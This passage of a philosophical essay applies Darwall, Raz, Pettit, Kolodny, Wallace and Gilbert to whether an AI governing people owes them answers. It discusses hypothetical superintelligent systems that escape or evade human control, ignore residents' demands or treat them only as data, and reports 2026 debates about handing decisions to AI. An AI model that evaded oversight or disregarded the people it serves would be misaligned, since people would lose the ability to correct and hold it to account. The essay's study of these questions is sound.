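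Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why it would be difficult to judge a superintelligence's record. The AI might change the world so much that nobody could make the obvious comparison with what would have happened without it. It could also predict and influence the measures people would use to judge it. In the worst case, only the AI could tell whether those measures captured what people cared about.

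Rost also thinks that superintelligence exposes a gap in republican theory. Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming an institution, for example by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. But if the domination comes from the AI's superior ability, there is no institution to reform. A constitution might give people the right to override the AI, but this would help little if they had no practical way to do it. Rost concludes that the problem calls for new theory. His conclusion assumes a system that outperforms every human institution across a broad range of government, and perhaps at evading control too. However, a system can be more intelligent than people without having power over them, as with chess programs that beat every human player.

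### Getting an answer and being able to stop the system

A system can therefore give people one of the things that Darwall and Pettit ask for without giving them the other.

| | It treats people's demands as claims on it | It ignores their demands or treats them only as data |
|---|---|---|
| **They can overrule it or switch it off** | A housing system that gives tenants its reasons and lets them reverse its decisions. It answers to them and doesn't dominate them. | A weak AI that ignores whatever Ana says until she switches it off. It doesn't answer to her, but it doesn't dominate her. |
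| **They cannot overrule it** | A superintelligence that sincerely answers every complaint. It answers to Ana, but it dominates her. | Version 2 of Ana's system, run by a superintelligence. It dominates her and doesn't answer to her. |

Suppose the weak AI is a program for booking repairs. Ana tells it three times that the boiler is fine and the window is broken, but it keeps sending someone to fix the boiler. She switches it off and phones a window repairer herself. The program never treated anything she said as a claim, but she has lost little more than an afternoon, because the decision remained hers.

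If instead only her landlord could switch the program off, she would be in his power, and the program would be one of his tools. Maas, in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, treats the uncontrolled power of online platforms as a problem of this kind. Hamilton reports a similar point from Sparks and Jayaram, who think that algorithms have no wills and so cannot themselves dominate anyone. They even argue that government by algorithm could reduce domination by leaving less to officials' discretion. But they accept that a bank's lending algorithm might simply transmit its creators' will, and they want citizens to have enough influence over the bank's officials to challenge its decisions.

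The superintelligence that answers sincerely is more puzzling. Suppose Ana and her neighbours demand the power to overrule it. A system that answers to them has to meet this demand or justify refusing, so suppose it agrees and promises to stop whatever they vote against. On Darwall's view the promise makes a real difference, because they now have a claim that the system must respect. Sparrow would object that it could still break the promise. Rost discusses several reasons why a superintelligence might accept correction. It might value being corrected, it might come to endorse correction through its own reasoning, its architecture might make evasion impossible, or it might not be capable enough to evade control. Only the last two would satisfy a strict republican, since otherwise the system's restraint would depend on its own will. So an agent that nobody can constrain might give people everything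 Darwall asks for but be unable to give them what Pettit asks for.

### Whether accountability needs enforcement

If nobody can impose anything on such a system, it may seem wrong to call it accountable. Rost follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctionability. A central bank is transparent because it publishes the minutes of its meetings, answerable because its head has to explain its decisions to legislators, and sanctionable because politicians can replace its leadership. By this standard, a superintelligence that explained itself perfectly would still not be fully accountable, because nobody could impose consequences on it.

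In Darwall's sense, accountability depends on authority, which can survive the loss of any power to enforce it. If a borrower flees to a country where no court can reach him, he still owes the money. The lender can demand it, blame him for not paying, or forgive the debt, none of which would make sense if leaving the country had ended the debt. Enforcement isn't sufficient for accountability either, since Ana can switch off the repair program without getting an answer from it.

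Suppose the borrower writes every month from abroad, explains his situation, and sends the full instalment. He treats himself as accountable, and the lender gets what he is owed. But the lender has no way to make him continue. Ana would be in the same position with a sincere superintelligence. It would be accountable to her in the sense that it owed her an answer and gave her one, but neither she nor anyone else could hold it to account if it stopped answering.

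Enforcement also provides evidence that a complaint counts. When a court makes an official reverse a decision she wanted to keep, everyone can see that the complaint had force even though she opposed it. If a system gives way only when it chooses to, Ana may not be able to tell whether it treats her complaints as claims or has merely learned that residents calm down faster when it explains itself and occasionally concedes.

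In human institutions, each of the three parts of accountability can compensate for weakness in another. A secretive central bank may still have to testify, and its head may still be fired. Rost argues that this would not work with a superintelligence, because all three parts depend on someone being able to judge its performance independently. That is a good reason to want enforcement before handing over power, even if accountability in Darwall's sense can exist without it.

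### Kolodny on being made an inferior

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misunderstood what troubles us about masters and despots. Kolodny (2023) argues that people have claims against inferiority, or claims not to stand below anyone else in a social hierarchy. Wilson (2024), in a review of Kolodny's book *The Pecking Order*, explains that these hierarchies consist of inequalities in power, authority or regard (which includes respect and courtesy). The inequalities matter less, or not at all, if they are brief, easy to escape or limited in scope, or if the same people are equals in some other relationship.

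One of Kolodny's arguments against republicans is that their complaint can never be resolved. Your neighbours could always band together and attack you, and any body strong enough to restrain the state could also turn on you. Pettit answers that people who might form a group are not yet an agent with power over you. Drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no joint power to attack cyclists because they have no shared plan to do so. A superintelligence would already be a single agent able to make plans, so Pettit could count it as dominating people without counting their neighbours too.

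Kolodny also argues that domination misses some of what is wrong with hierarchy. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) discusses Dorothea Gädeke's example of a taxi driver who passes a person of colour and picks up a white person standing behind. The driver has no power to interfere with the first person's choices, but the slight still expresses a social hierarchy. In *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, Icardi (2025) defends republicanism with Gädeke's theory that a capacity to interfere is domination only if it rests on a robust, structural inequality of power. Kolodny replies that this is really a theory of hierarchy, and takes it to confirm that the idea of domination is an "unstable amalgam" of two concerns, invasion and inferiority.

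Kolodny's view has a strange consequence for AI. He holds that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another, so the officials who run a state can be your superiors, but the state itself can't. If executives direct Ana's AI, she may have a complaint about being their inferior. If the AI has escaped everyone's control, it seems that she is nobody's inferior, so she loses that complaint just when the danger looks greatest. But Kolodny was writing about states and other collective bodies, and it seems odd to rank a person against a government department. Ranking Ana against a single system that talks to her and outthinks her is less odd, and Sparrow makes this kind of ranking when he compares people to pets.

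Pettit objects that Kolodny makes too much depend on attitudes. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. Pettit says that if the problem is subordination, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well disposed towards her, but he would still dominate her until the law changed. Torvald's goodwill may not be enough to end the subordination, though. On Pettit's own summary of Kolodny, the weaker party's submission can be sufficient for subordination, and submission includes feeling grateful that the other person doesn't use his power. People living under a generous superintelligence might well feel grateful in this way.

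Kolodny also separates being heard from being an equal. He says a learned slave might be "a voice worth hearing" while clearly being made inferior in other respects. But people could consult the slave for his learning without accepting that he could demand anything of them, much as version 2 listens to Ana to learn how content she is. So the example doesn't show that someone whose demands counted could still be an inferior.

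Getting rid of inferiority also would not guarantee that anyone's demands counted. Version 2 could treat every resident of the city as it treats Ana, including the mayor and the executives of the company that built it. It would then treat no resident as inferior to another, but it still would not answer any of them.

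## The view that good results can give an AI authority

Version 2 of Ana's system answers nobody, but it may still give residents better instructions than they would give themselves. On the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority, that can be enough to make the instructions binding. Raz called his theory the service conception because it treats authority as a service to the people under it. In *The Problem of Authority*, he explains that he wanted to know what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another", and what standing a demand to do so could have. He accepts that the theory is thin and relies on very few ideas.

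### The normal justification thesis

Raz stated his central idea, the normal justification thesis, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and McBride (2011) quotes it in full in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. According to the thesis, the normal way to establish that one person, A, has authority over another, B, is to show that B is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to him, other than A's directives, if he accepts those directives "as authoritatively binding" and tries to follow them than if he tries to follow the reasons directly.

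The reasons are B's own, whether or not he has noticed them. Raz leaves A's directives out of the comparison because otherwise A could gain authority by issuing orders and counting obedience as success. When B accepts a directive as binding, he lets it replace some of the reasons he would otherwise weigh, whereas advice would only be one more thing to consider. Raz calls a binding directive a pre-emptive reason.

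In 2006 Raz set out a further requirement for authority, the independence condition. Getting the decision right must be more important than making it without an authority's help. A matchmaking service might choose better friends for someone than he would choose himself. But if choosing one's own friends is more important than choosing them well, the service has no authority over his friendships, however good its record.

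### Ana's inhaler

Suppose that on 100 mornings a year Ana wakes up unsure whether to take an extra dose from her inhaler. She wants to breathe easily and stay out of hospital, but the extra dose makes her hands shake at work. On 70 of those mornings she makes the choice that her reasons best support. The AI has the pollen count and years of her readings, and it identifies that choice on 95.

Ana and the AI are both right on 67 mornings and both wrong on 2. They disagree on the other 31, and the AI is right on 28 of those. If Ana always follows the AI, she is right on 95 mornings. If she instead overrules it on the ten mornings when she feels surest that it is wrong, and she is right on two of them, her total falls to 89. Unless she can pick out the three mornings when she is right and the AI is wrong, she does best to leave her own judgment out. This is why Raz thinks that a directive should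 replace a person's own weighing of the reasons.

So the AI meets the normal justification thesis. It probably meets the independence condition too, since few people care much about working out their own inhaler doses. It therefore seems to have authority over Ana's doses. When it instructs her to take one, she has a duty to take it, even on the five mornings when the instruction is mistaken. She need not have agreed to this, and the AI need not listen to her objections or apologize for its mistakes, because none of that affects the comparison between 95 and 70.

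This kind of authority extends only as far as the comparison supports it. If Ana's neighbour is a lung specialist who gets 96 out of 100 of her own doses right, she is free to ignore the AI. Even if the AI were also right 95 times out of 100 about where people should live, it might still have no authority to move Ana across the river, because where to live is much more plausibly something people should decide for themselves.

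The theory also does not support steering. Raz wrote in 1986 that using power over someone is an exercise of authority only if it includes an appeal for compliance, which is why authorities typically give instructions. Suppose that instead of telling Ana to take the dose, the system switches on the lamp beside her inhaler when she is most likely to reach for the inhaler. She gets the same 95 mornings right, but the system has given her no directive to accept as binding. A designer could defend the lamp on other grounds, but could not claim that Ana had a duty to obey.

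### Darwall's financial expert

Darwall answered Raz in *Authority and Reasons: Exclusionary and Second-Personal* (2010) with a case about his own retirement, which McBride reproduces. Darwall has prudent reasons to save, apart from any obligation to support himself or anyone else, and he would save better if he simply followed a financial expert's directives. He allows that making his own choices has value, but supposes that this value doesn't outweigh the benefit of following her, which is meant to satisfy the independence condition. He also supposes that treating her directives as advice would not work as well, so he has to treat her as someone who can tell him to invest, not only that he should.

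Even so, she has no authority over him. If he spends the money on a boat, he has been foolish, and she may say so, but he hasn't disobeyed her and owes her no explanation. Having a good reason to follow someone does not make you accountable to them. Darwall thinks this counts against Raz on Raz's own terms, because Raz held that anyone who exercises authority invokes a duty to obey. The normal justification thesis concerns only how well people comply with reasons they already have, which doesn't establish a right to obedience.

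In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall calls better compliance a reason "of the wrong kind" for authority. He agrees with Raz that authoritative directives pre-empt other reasons, but he thinks they do so because the person who receives them is accountable for complying. Reasons can also pre-empt others without accountability, as when a man lets his rule against stepping on feet override everything else but answers to nobody for following it. Ana could treat the AI's instructions about her inhaler in the same way. If she then left it in the drawer one morning, she might regret it, but it would be odd for the AI to forgive her, because she was not accountable to it.

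Raz replied that he agreed about the expert, and that his thesis had never implied otherwise. She has epistemic authority, so Darwall should believe what she tells him about pension funds. But once she has named the best fund and he believes her, he knows which fund to choose as well as she does, so he gains nothing more by treating her word as an order. McBride draws from this the general principle that A does not satisfy the thesis on a matter if, once A has given the instruction, B knows as much about it as A does.

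The principle changes the conclusion about Ana's inhaler. Once the AI tells her that the extra dose is best this morning and she believes it, she knows this too. The AI is then a very good adviser about her asthma, but its record gives it no authority over her. Raz's reply is less convincing if Ana believes the AI at seven o'clock but talks herself out of it by eight. She might then do better to treat its advice as an order, as Darwall supposed in his own case, but that would not make her accountable to it.

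McBride finds a second principle in Raz's reply, that for A to have authority over B, B must be able to know that A knows better. Ana can check the AI's record on her asthma against her own diary. But if Rost is right that people could not independently judge a superintelligence's performance, it might make excellent decisions and still have no authority on Raz's theory.

### Being right and being the boss

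In Raz's clearest cases of authority, the instruction itself settles what people should do. His main examples are coordination, such as deciding which side of the road to drive on, and drawing a precise line where reasoning alone can justify only a vague one. Suppose Ana's clinic has one machine for testing lungs and forty patients who need it. Before the AI issues a timetable, there is no fact about when Ana should come, so nobody could work it out from medical knowledge. Once the AI gives her nine o'clock on Tuesday, she should come then. An AI that ran a city would constantly make decisions like this.

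The political philosopher David Estlund would still ask what gives the AI the right to make them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that some people know better than others what a society should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks authority needs a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view, and people can reasonably disagree about who is wise. An AI's public record of success might settle some of that disagreement, but his question would remain even if everyone agreed the AI was usually right.

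Suppose two AI systems each produce an equally good timetable of patients' appointments. The first gives Ana nine o'clock on Tuesday, and the second gives her three o'clock on Thursday. She would do better by following either than by turning up when she liked, so each system seems to meet Raz's thesis. A defender of Raz would probably say that authority belongs to the system the other patients are following. It would be sensible for Ana to come at the time that system gives her, but the difference between the two systems is then that people already obey one of them, which doesn't show that it has a right to their obedience.

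A defender of Raz can best answer Darwall by starting with the obligations that Darwall deliberately left out of his retirement case. Ana owes the other patients a fair turn at the machine. If she pushes in on Monday, the patient whose slot she takes can complain that she took time the timetable had given him. The patients had claims on one another before the AI existed, and the AI has worked out what those claims require on a particular day. Good results can therefore help to explain why Ana is accountable for following the AI's directives. This answers Darwall's objection in many of the cases that matter most in public life, since much of what governments ask of people concerns what they owe to others.

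On this answer, however, Ana is accountable to the other patients. The AI is like a traffic light, which drivers have to obey although they owe it nothing. If the patients all agreed to use a sign-up sheet instead, the AI would have no grounds for complaint. The patients might also want to know why the timetable gives some of them the worst hours, and the thesis leaves open what anyone who draws up a timetable owes them in reply. Raz acknowledged that his account might have "sins of omission", but he doubted that adding second-personal reasons would improve it.

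### If standing matters only because it makes lives better

Welfarists hold that only people's well-being matters in itself. They can still want Ana to have standing. Her complaints contain information the system needs, officials who have to explain themselves are less likely to abuse their power, and people may be happier when someone hears them out. John Stuart Mill compared a duty to a debt that others may exact, but the only reason he could give for society to protect a person's rights was general utility.

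Welfarists can also explain why people should not recalculate the value of a right each time it gets in the way. An official who broke his promises to residents whenever he thought it would do more good would often be wrong, usually in his own favour, so it is safer for him to treat their claims as fixed. But this argument depends on human bias and error. If an AI predicted the effects of its decisions accurately and had no interests of its own, a welfarist would have much less reason to make it treat Ana's claims as fixed. She could lose the standing she had against a housing officer when a better decision-maker takes his place. For now a welfarist can reply that nobody knows which systems are accurate enough to trust, but that reply weakens as the systems improve.

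Defenders of this view must also decide what the AI should promote. Suppose Ana wants to keep living near her sister, though she knows she would be healthier and, on the whole, happier elsewhere. A system that promotes her health and happiness will move her. A system that satisfies preferences will let her stay, but it then gives her will some weight even when following it makes her life worse. Darwall traces the appeal of counting preferences to people's equal claims, and he regards letting someone's will guide you against his own welfare as a form of respect. If he is right, preference-based utilitarianism owes its appeal to the kind of standing that welfarists hoped to explain by the benefits of people having it.

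A welfarist can answer that having your life go well just means getting what you want. This is hard to believe of people who knowingly sacrifice their own good for someone else's. Like the officials who cast the missing woman's vote for her in the referendum, a system could also give Ana's preference exactly the weight it was due without answering her.

Darwall argues that good results don't give anyone authority, and he applies this point to punishment. Here he follows Strawson, who objected to defending blame by its useful effects. Citing deterrence statistics to a burglar doesn't show him why others may hold him responsible. Most welfarists would reply that a practice with good enough effects needs no further authority.

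### Who wants AI to make the decisions

In November 2026 executives at the leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, do so. Their argument, which resembles Raz's thesis, is that refusing to give AI control becomes irrational or even unethical once it demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer.

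Mills attributed similar views to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that there would also be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. This second view is close to Raz's independence condition.

Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a Newsweek report, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, where faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. He also said that Axios had blurred the difference between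 letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he calls letting AI complete such tasks clearly desirable in many cases, though he thinks it may make sense to slow or stop some uses. Axios stood by its report.

Ana can choose a car that drives her to work for its safety record without accepting anyone's authority, because the car gives her no orders. But a law that forbids her to drive because the car is safer does claim authority over her. Amodei's reply puts legitimacy ahead of efficiency, which implies that good results alone could not justify AI in making such laws. The essay *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* similarly argues that Raz's thesis fails to capture what makes a democratic authority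 legitimate. For example, a parliament may have the right to settle a question even if a panel of experts would settle it better.

Many uses of AI fall between governing and doing a task. The philosophers Price and Vold imagine an AI that allocates a health system's resources more fairly and efficiently than people can. The managers who commission it see it as completing a task, but for a patient waiting for an operation, it is deciding who gets treated. Price and Vold worry that people could end up in a "well-curated moral zoo" with fences they don't notice, yet they conclude that generally intelligent machines will also need "moral authority". Safety may well require machines with sound moral judgment, but that leaves open Estlund's question of whether such machines may tell anyone what to do.

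The essayist Scott Alexander would go much further than Amodei. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as preferring to let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish that the AI was aligned, and asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play. Raz's theory can accommodate her first objection, since it requires that people be able to know that an authority knows better. Her second objection would still apply even if the AI's record were perfect.

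It is hard to tell how many people share Alexander's view. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites one observer, Teslo, who estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, with higher support inside the companies. Williams also doubts Amodei's denial, partly because other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

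Others expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus". He argues against it in Ball (2026), *The Silent Consensus*, an essay he first gave as a lecture at Harvard and published as his own view, not OpenAI's. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience that people in the industry agree that the outcome is inevitable, not that it is good. He said he despised the consensus, but conceded that liberalism might have to give up many of its basic tenets if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors.

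Leaders at rival companies also oppose a handover. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept it. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that none of the companies has a workable alternative. The only less bad option he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

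Most of these opponents talk about keeping control, which is the republicans' concern. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, objected on the ground of authority. Citing Genesis, he told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". That objection applies however good an AI's results are, although people who don't share his faith would need another basis for it.

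## The view that people have claims whether or not they can press them

Suppose a city's AI has a complete and correct account of what it owes each resident and always follows it. It keeps its promises to Ana, never lies to her, and lets her stay in her old flat if she has a claim to, but it never discusses any of this with her. The argument against version 2 assumes that having a claim partly consists in having the authority to demand that others honour it. If so, this system still denies Ana something. Several philosophers reject that assumption, though they agree that people have claims on one another and that breaking a directed duty wrongs someone.

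### Wallace on claims and complaints

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace defends this view in *The Moral Nexus* (2019). He treats the whole morality of right and wrong as a network of directed duties, which people owe one another because they are moral equals who share a world and can affect each other. He models these duties on promises. If I promise to phone you tomorrow, you have a claim on me to do it, and I should plan the rest of my day around the call.

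Darwall could agree with this much, but he thinks you have a claim on me because you have the authority to demand the call and hold me accountable for making it. For Wallace, the claim comes first and explains why you may blame me if I forget to call. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), he writes that ignoring a moral requirement matters to other people and gives them "a basis for reactions in the general register of blame".

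On Wallace's view, breaking a claim makes someone accountable, so a system could honour every claim Ana had without answering to anyone, unless one of her claims was to an explanation. His view allows for such a claim, since he suggests that people owe each other whatever is required by principles nobody could reasonably reject. Ana might reasonably reject any principle that let a system decide where she lives without explaining the decision. But an explanation would then be one more thing the system owed her, like a dry flat, and the system might not owe her one where she had little interest in getting it.

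This system is better than Darwall's man who avoids stepping on feet but thinks he owes this to nobody. Stern (2014), in *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, imagines a passer-by who sees one man standing on another's foot and causing him agony. The passer-by could easily help, and Stern thinks he has a duty to, because walking past would wrong the man in pain. The passer-by may help for that reason without thinking that he is responding to a demand. An AI could likewise see Ana as someone it could wrong, and recognise that it owed her an apology if it did.

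Darwall could reply that the man in pain would rightly resent the passer-by for walking on, and that resenting someone means holding them to a demand. Stern answers that the resentment may be justified because the passer-by wronged the man. In that case, the duty comes from the wrong and the demand comes afterwards.

Schaab (2022), in *Moral Obligation*, objects that Wallace makes claims too much like ordinary facts about people. One person can be cleverer than another without the two having any dealings, and on Schaab's reading Wallace's claims hold between people in a similar way. Schaab quotes Frances Kamm on what someone who respects such a right could truthfully tell the person who has it, "it's nothing personal, there's nothing between us, but you're really something". Ana's system could tell her the same. If it got one of her claims wrong, Schaab thinks Wallace could explain why that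 was a mistake, but not why she could hold the system accountable. Wallace's answer is that people naturally take a special interest in whether others meet their claims. That explains why Ana would mind, but minding isn't enough to entitle her to hold the system accountable.

In *Bipolar Obligation*, Darwall (2013) replies to Wallace using one of Wallace's own examples. Wallace had written that when he was indignant about Robert Mugabe's treatment of dissidents in Zimbabwe, Mugabe's reason to treat them humanely did not come from Wallace's authority. If anyone's authority was at issue, it was the dissidents'. Darwall argues that to accept their complaint, Mugabe would have to accept that their resentment was justified, which means blaming himself, and communicate this to them, not just let them vent. Darwall says that if a victim finds a sincere admission of guilt in the wrongdoer's diary,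 it is not an apology, because he didn't address it to her. Similarly, an AI that only recorded its failures towards Ana in a log would not have apologized to her.

Darwall concludes that nobody can fully acknowledge having wronged someone without recognising an authority to make demands. This seems right about what should happen after a wrong. But Wallace could accept it and still maintain that both Mugabe's duty not to have the dissidents beaten and the authority to complain came from the dissidents' claims.

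### Duties that exist before anyone demands anything

People have a duty not to enslave others even if nobody demands that they refrain. This is awkward for Darwall, who thinks that demands give people reasons they would not otherwise have had, and that all moral obligation works this way. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* argues that these two claims create a dilemma. If a demand creates a new reason, the duty can't have existed before the demand, but if the duty already existed, the demand seems to add no reason, since the person making it only points out what the other had to do anyway.

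Darwall answers that a duty depends on someone's authority to make a demand, whether or not anyone makes it. He points out that otherwise you would have no right to keep strangers off your feet until you had told them to stay off. In his *Reply to Korsgaard, Wallace, and Watson* (2007), which Schaab quotes, he says that some demands are "in force" even if nobody addresses them, provided that "no one could reasonably reject principles that would warrant them".

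An obvious objection is that if the principles settle what people may demand, someone who makes a demand seems only to report what the principles require. Schaab defends Darwall by comparing demands to moves in chess. Moving the pieces counts as castling only because of the rules of chess. Schaab argues that the principles are likewise part of what makes something a demand, so a person who relies on them is not appealing to anything beyond the authority to make demands. Stern is not persuaded by the idea of demands that nobody has made. He asks whether the demands of an ideal moral community can bind actual people any more than a hypothetical contract can.

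Suppose Ana tells the repair workers not to come to her flat before ten. Her demand gives them a new duty, since they would otherwise have been free to come at nine. They also have a duty not to steal her jewellery, though she has never told them not to. Darwall can explain the second duty as a demand already in force, and Wallace can explain the first as part of her claim to decide who enters her home.

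Darwall's solution to the dilemma raises a problem when we apply it to AI. If demands can be in force without anyone making them, a system could work out many of them and comply without ever hearing from Ana. Darwall would still object if the system denied that she could hold it to them. But what she actually said would matter mainly for things that are hers to decide, such as when the workers may come or whether she stays near her sister.

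### Korsgaard and the voice within

Korsgaard thinks reasons get their authority from inside the person who acts on them. When I notice I am tempted to do something, I can ask whether I should. If I decide I should not, I have given myself an instruction, and I am answerable to myself if I ignore it. Korsgaard calls this a second-personal voice within. She concedes that by itself this shows only that I owe it to myself, not to you, to treat you in a certain way.

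An AI that reasoned like this might hold itself to very high standards in dealing with Ana, but see any lapse as a matter for its own conscience. Ana would be like a woman whose husband is faithful only because he could not respect himself otherwise. If he had an affair, he would think he had let himself down rather than wronged her.

Korsgaard also objects that Darwall's standpoint seems optional. Darwall says that someone who never held herself or anybody else responsible, and never resented anything, would overlook reasons she really has. Korsgaard replies that unless this person has some reason to take up the standpoint from which those reasons are visible, she may never find out. Darwall points out that people find it very hard to avoid holding one another responsible, and that even Stalin felt resentment and made excuses for himself. He concedes that this doesn't settle the philosophical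 question. His observation about people is even less help with a machine, which might have no tendency to resent anyone.

Darwall also replies that the second-person standpoint is a kind of first-person standpoint. When I consider your demand, I still decide what to do, but I decide as someone accountable to others. According to Schaab's *Kant and the Second Person*, Darwall objects only to theories that leave out this accountability.

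Pauer-Studer (2010), in *The Moral Standpoint*, suggests that the difference between the two philosophers largely disappears in moral reasoning. Kant's test for right action already requires me to ask whether other people could consent to how I treat them, and she doubts that it matters whether I have this argument with them in my head or in person. That may be true if the only question is which conclusion is correct. But if an AI argued both sides internally, Ana might not know there was a dispute until the AI told her she had lost.

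### Watson's doubts about equality

Gary Watson and Korsgaard both commented on Darwall's book in a 2007 symposium in *Ethics*. Watson's main criticism, which Lerm (2015) finds convincing in *Moral reasons of our own*, is that Darwall's premises do not entail that people are equally accountable to one another. The sergeant can apparently grant that the private is able to hold himself to her order without granting that he may make demands of her. Korsgaard imagines a commander and a soldier who both believe that rank simply entitles one of them to command and requires the other to submit. They can give and obey orders without thinking of themselves as equals.

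The seventeenth-century philosopher Samuel Pufendorf thought that moral obligations were God's commands. Darwall argues that if God's authority over people is legitimate, then people must have authority over themselves, and so over one another. But having authority over one another would not give people authority over God. A superintelligence could similarly give people orders, blame them for disobeying, and accept that they could see why they should obey, while denying that it answered to them.

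On Schaab's reconstruction, Darwall replies that someone who can hold himself to a demand can also require that it be justifiable to him. Whoever makes the demand is then accountable to him for it. If this argument works, people could require a superintelligence to justify its orders. It is less clear that they could hold it accountable for what it did without giving orders, such as arranging the city so that they never needed orders.

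### Infants, animals and people beside a superintelligence

A father who neglects his newborn wrongs the baby, even though the baby can't demand anything. Wallace's view allows for this, because he argues that we can owe certain treatment to beings who lack the mental capacities that relations between adults involve. Similarly, Stern thinks his dog's suffering can be enough to give him a duty to take her to the vet. Darwall instead has the moral community make the demand on the dog's behalf. Stern objects that the duty would then not strictly be a duty to the dog. Darwall allows that we might have duties to animals and very young children, but he leaves these cases aside.

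If people lived alongside a superintelligence, they might seem to be in the dog's position. On Wallace's view they would still have their claims, because he doesn't base claims on the ability to press them. On Darwall's view their claims would depend on whether they kept their second-personal competence, the ability to recognise valid demands and hold themselves to them.

There is no obvious reason why people would lose the competence to make demands just because something cleverer had arrived. Babies lack it because they can't yet do what it requires, not because their parents are cleverer. An adult can do what it requires, and still could if a superintelligence ran her city. She doesn't need to understand surgery to demand that a surgeon keep a promise to her. A superintelligence also couldn't take away her standing by ignoring it. Korsgaard quotes Darwall's remark that "not even universal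 disrespect can destroy the dignity of free and rational persons".

Standing might become less useful to Ana, though. If the superintelligence acted for reasons too complicated for anyone to follow, she could demand an explanation but could not tell whether it was a good one, like a ten-year-old whose parents are explaining their mortgage. But a ten-year-old can tell when his parents have broken a promise, and many of the demands that matter most to Ana are no harder to understand than that.

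A more serious possibility is that people would gradually lose the competence to make and meet demands. Schaab argues that making a demand can be worthwhile even if it creates no new duty, because people who make and accept demands help to keep the practice going. Children learn to hold themselves responsible partly because adults start to treat them as responsible before they fully are. If a system met everyone's claims before they mentioned them, and quietly worked around anyone who behaved badly, people would get little practice at making demands or meeting them.

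After several generations of being managed by AI systems, people might really be like small children. On Wallace's view, they would still have their claims. On Darwall's view, trustees would have to press claims for them, and the only trustees capable of doing so might be the AI systems that the claims were against.

### Gilbert on joint commitments

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert agrees with Darwall that the standing to demand something is special, but in *Rights and Demands* (2018) she traces it to joint commitments rather than simply to being a person. People make a joint commitment when they openly express their readiness to be committed together, and none of them can then cancel it alone. In her best-known example, two people are walking together, and if one turns off without a word, the other has the standing to rebuke him and demand that he come back. Gilbert explains promises and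 agreements in the same way. She doubts that the moral wrongness of an act is enough to give a particular person the standing to demand that someone not do it.

If Gilbert is right and Ana shares no joint commitment with the AI, she has no standing to demand anything of it, however wrong it would be for it to mistreat her. The AI would have no standing to make demands of her either. She could still make demands of people, such as that the city council keep any agreement it had made with residents about how the system would treat them. She might also gain standing to make demands of the AI by agreeing with it that it would consult her before moving her, if it could commit itself. Accepting the developer's terms of service would not give her that standing, because that agreement is with the company.

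Slavery is a hard case for Gilbert's account. A slave and the man who bought him have made no joint commitment, but it is difficult to believe that the slave lacks the standing to demand his freedom. Gilbert can say that keeping him enslaved is a terrible wrong whether or not he has standing in her sense, but many people will see his demand as being as clear an example of standing as there could be. Her account is more convincing about things that people have no claim to until they agree on them, such as a monthly meeting at which Ana and her neighbours could question the system about its plans.

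## Whether an AI is the kind of thing that can owe anyone an answer

When a hurricane destroys a man's house, he may be furious, but he can't hold the hurricane responsible. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm explain in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons* that blame invites a reply, which a hurricane can't give. Similarly, a thermostat that leaves Ana cold doesn't disrespect her. Perhaps an AI also lacks second-personal competence, the ability to recognise a valid demand and act on it because it is valid. If so, version 2 of Ana's system, which treats her complaints only as data, can't deny her standing, just as the thermostat can't. This objection rejects the premise that an AI in charge of where Ana lives owes her the same respect as a human official would.

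Even if the objection is right, someone may still have wronged Ana. Suppose a council sends all housing complaints to a phone number that nobody answers. The phone can't disrespect anyone, but the council has taken charge of people's homes and arranged never to hear from the people who live in them. If Ana's AI has no more competence than the phone, the council that put her under it may have wronged her in the same way. If the AI does have the competence, it could have answered her, and it wronged her by refusing. The council may share the blame, as an employer does when it lets a clerk ignore the public.

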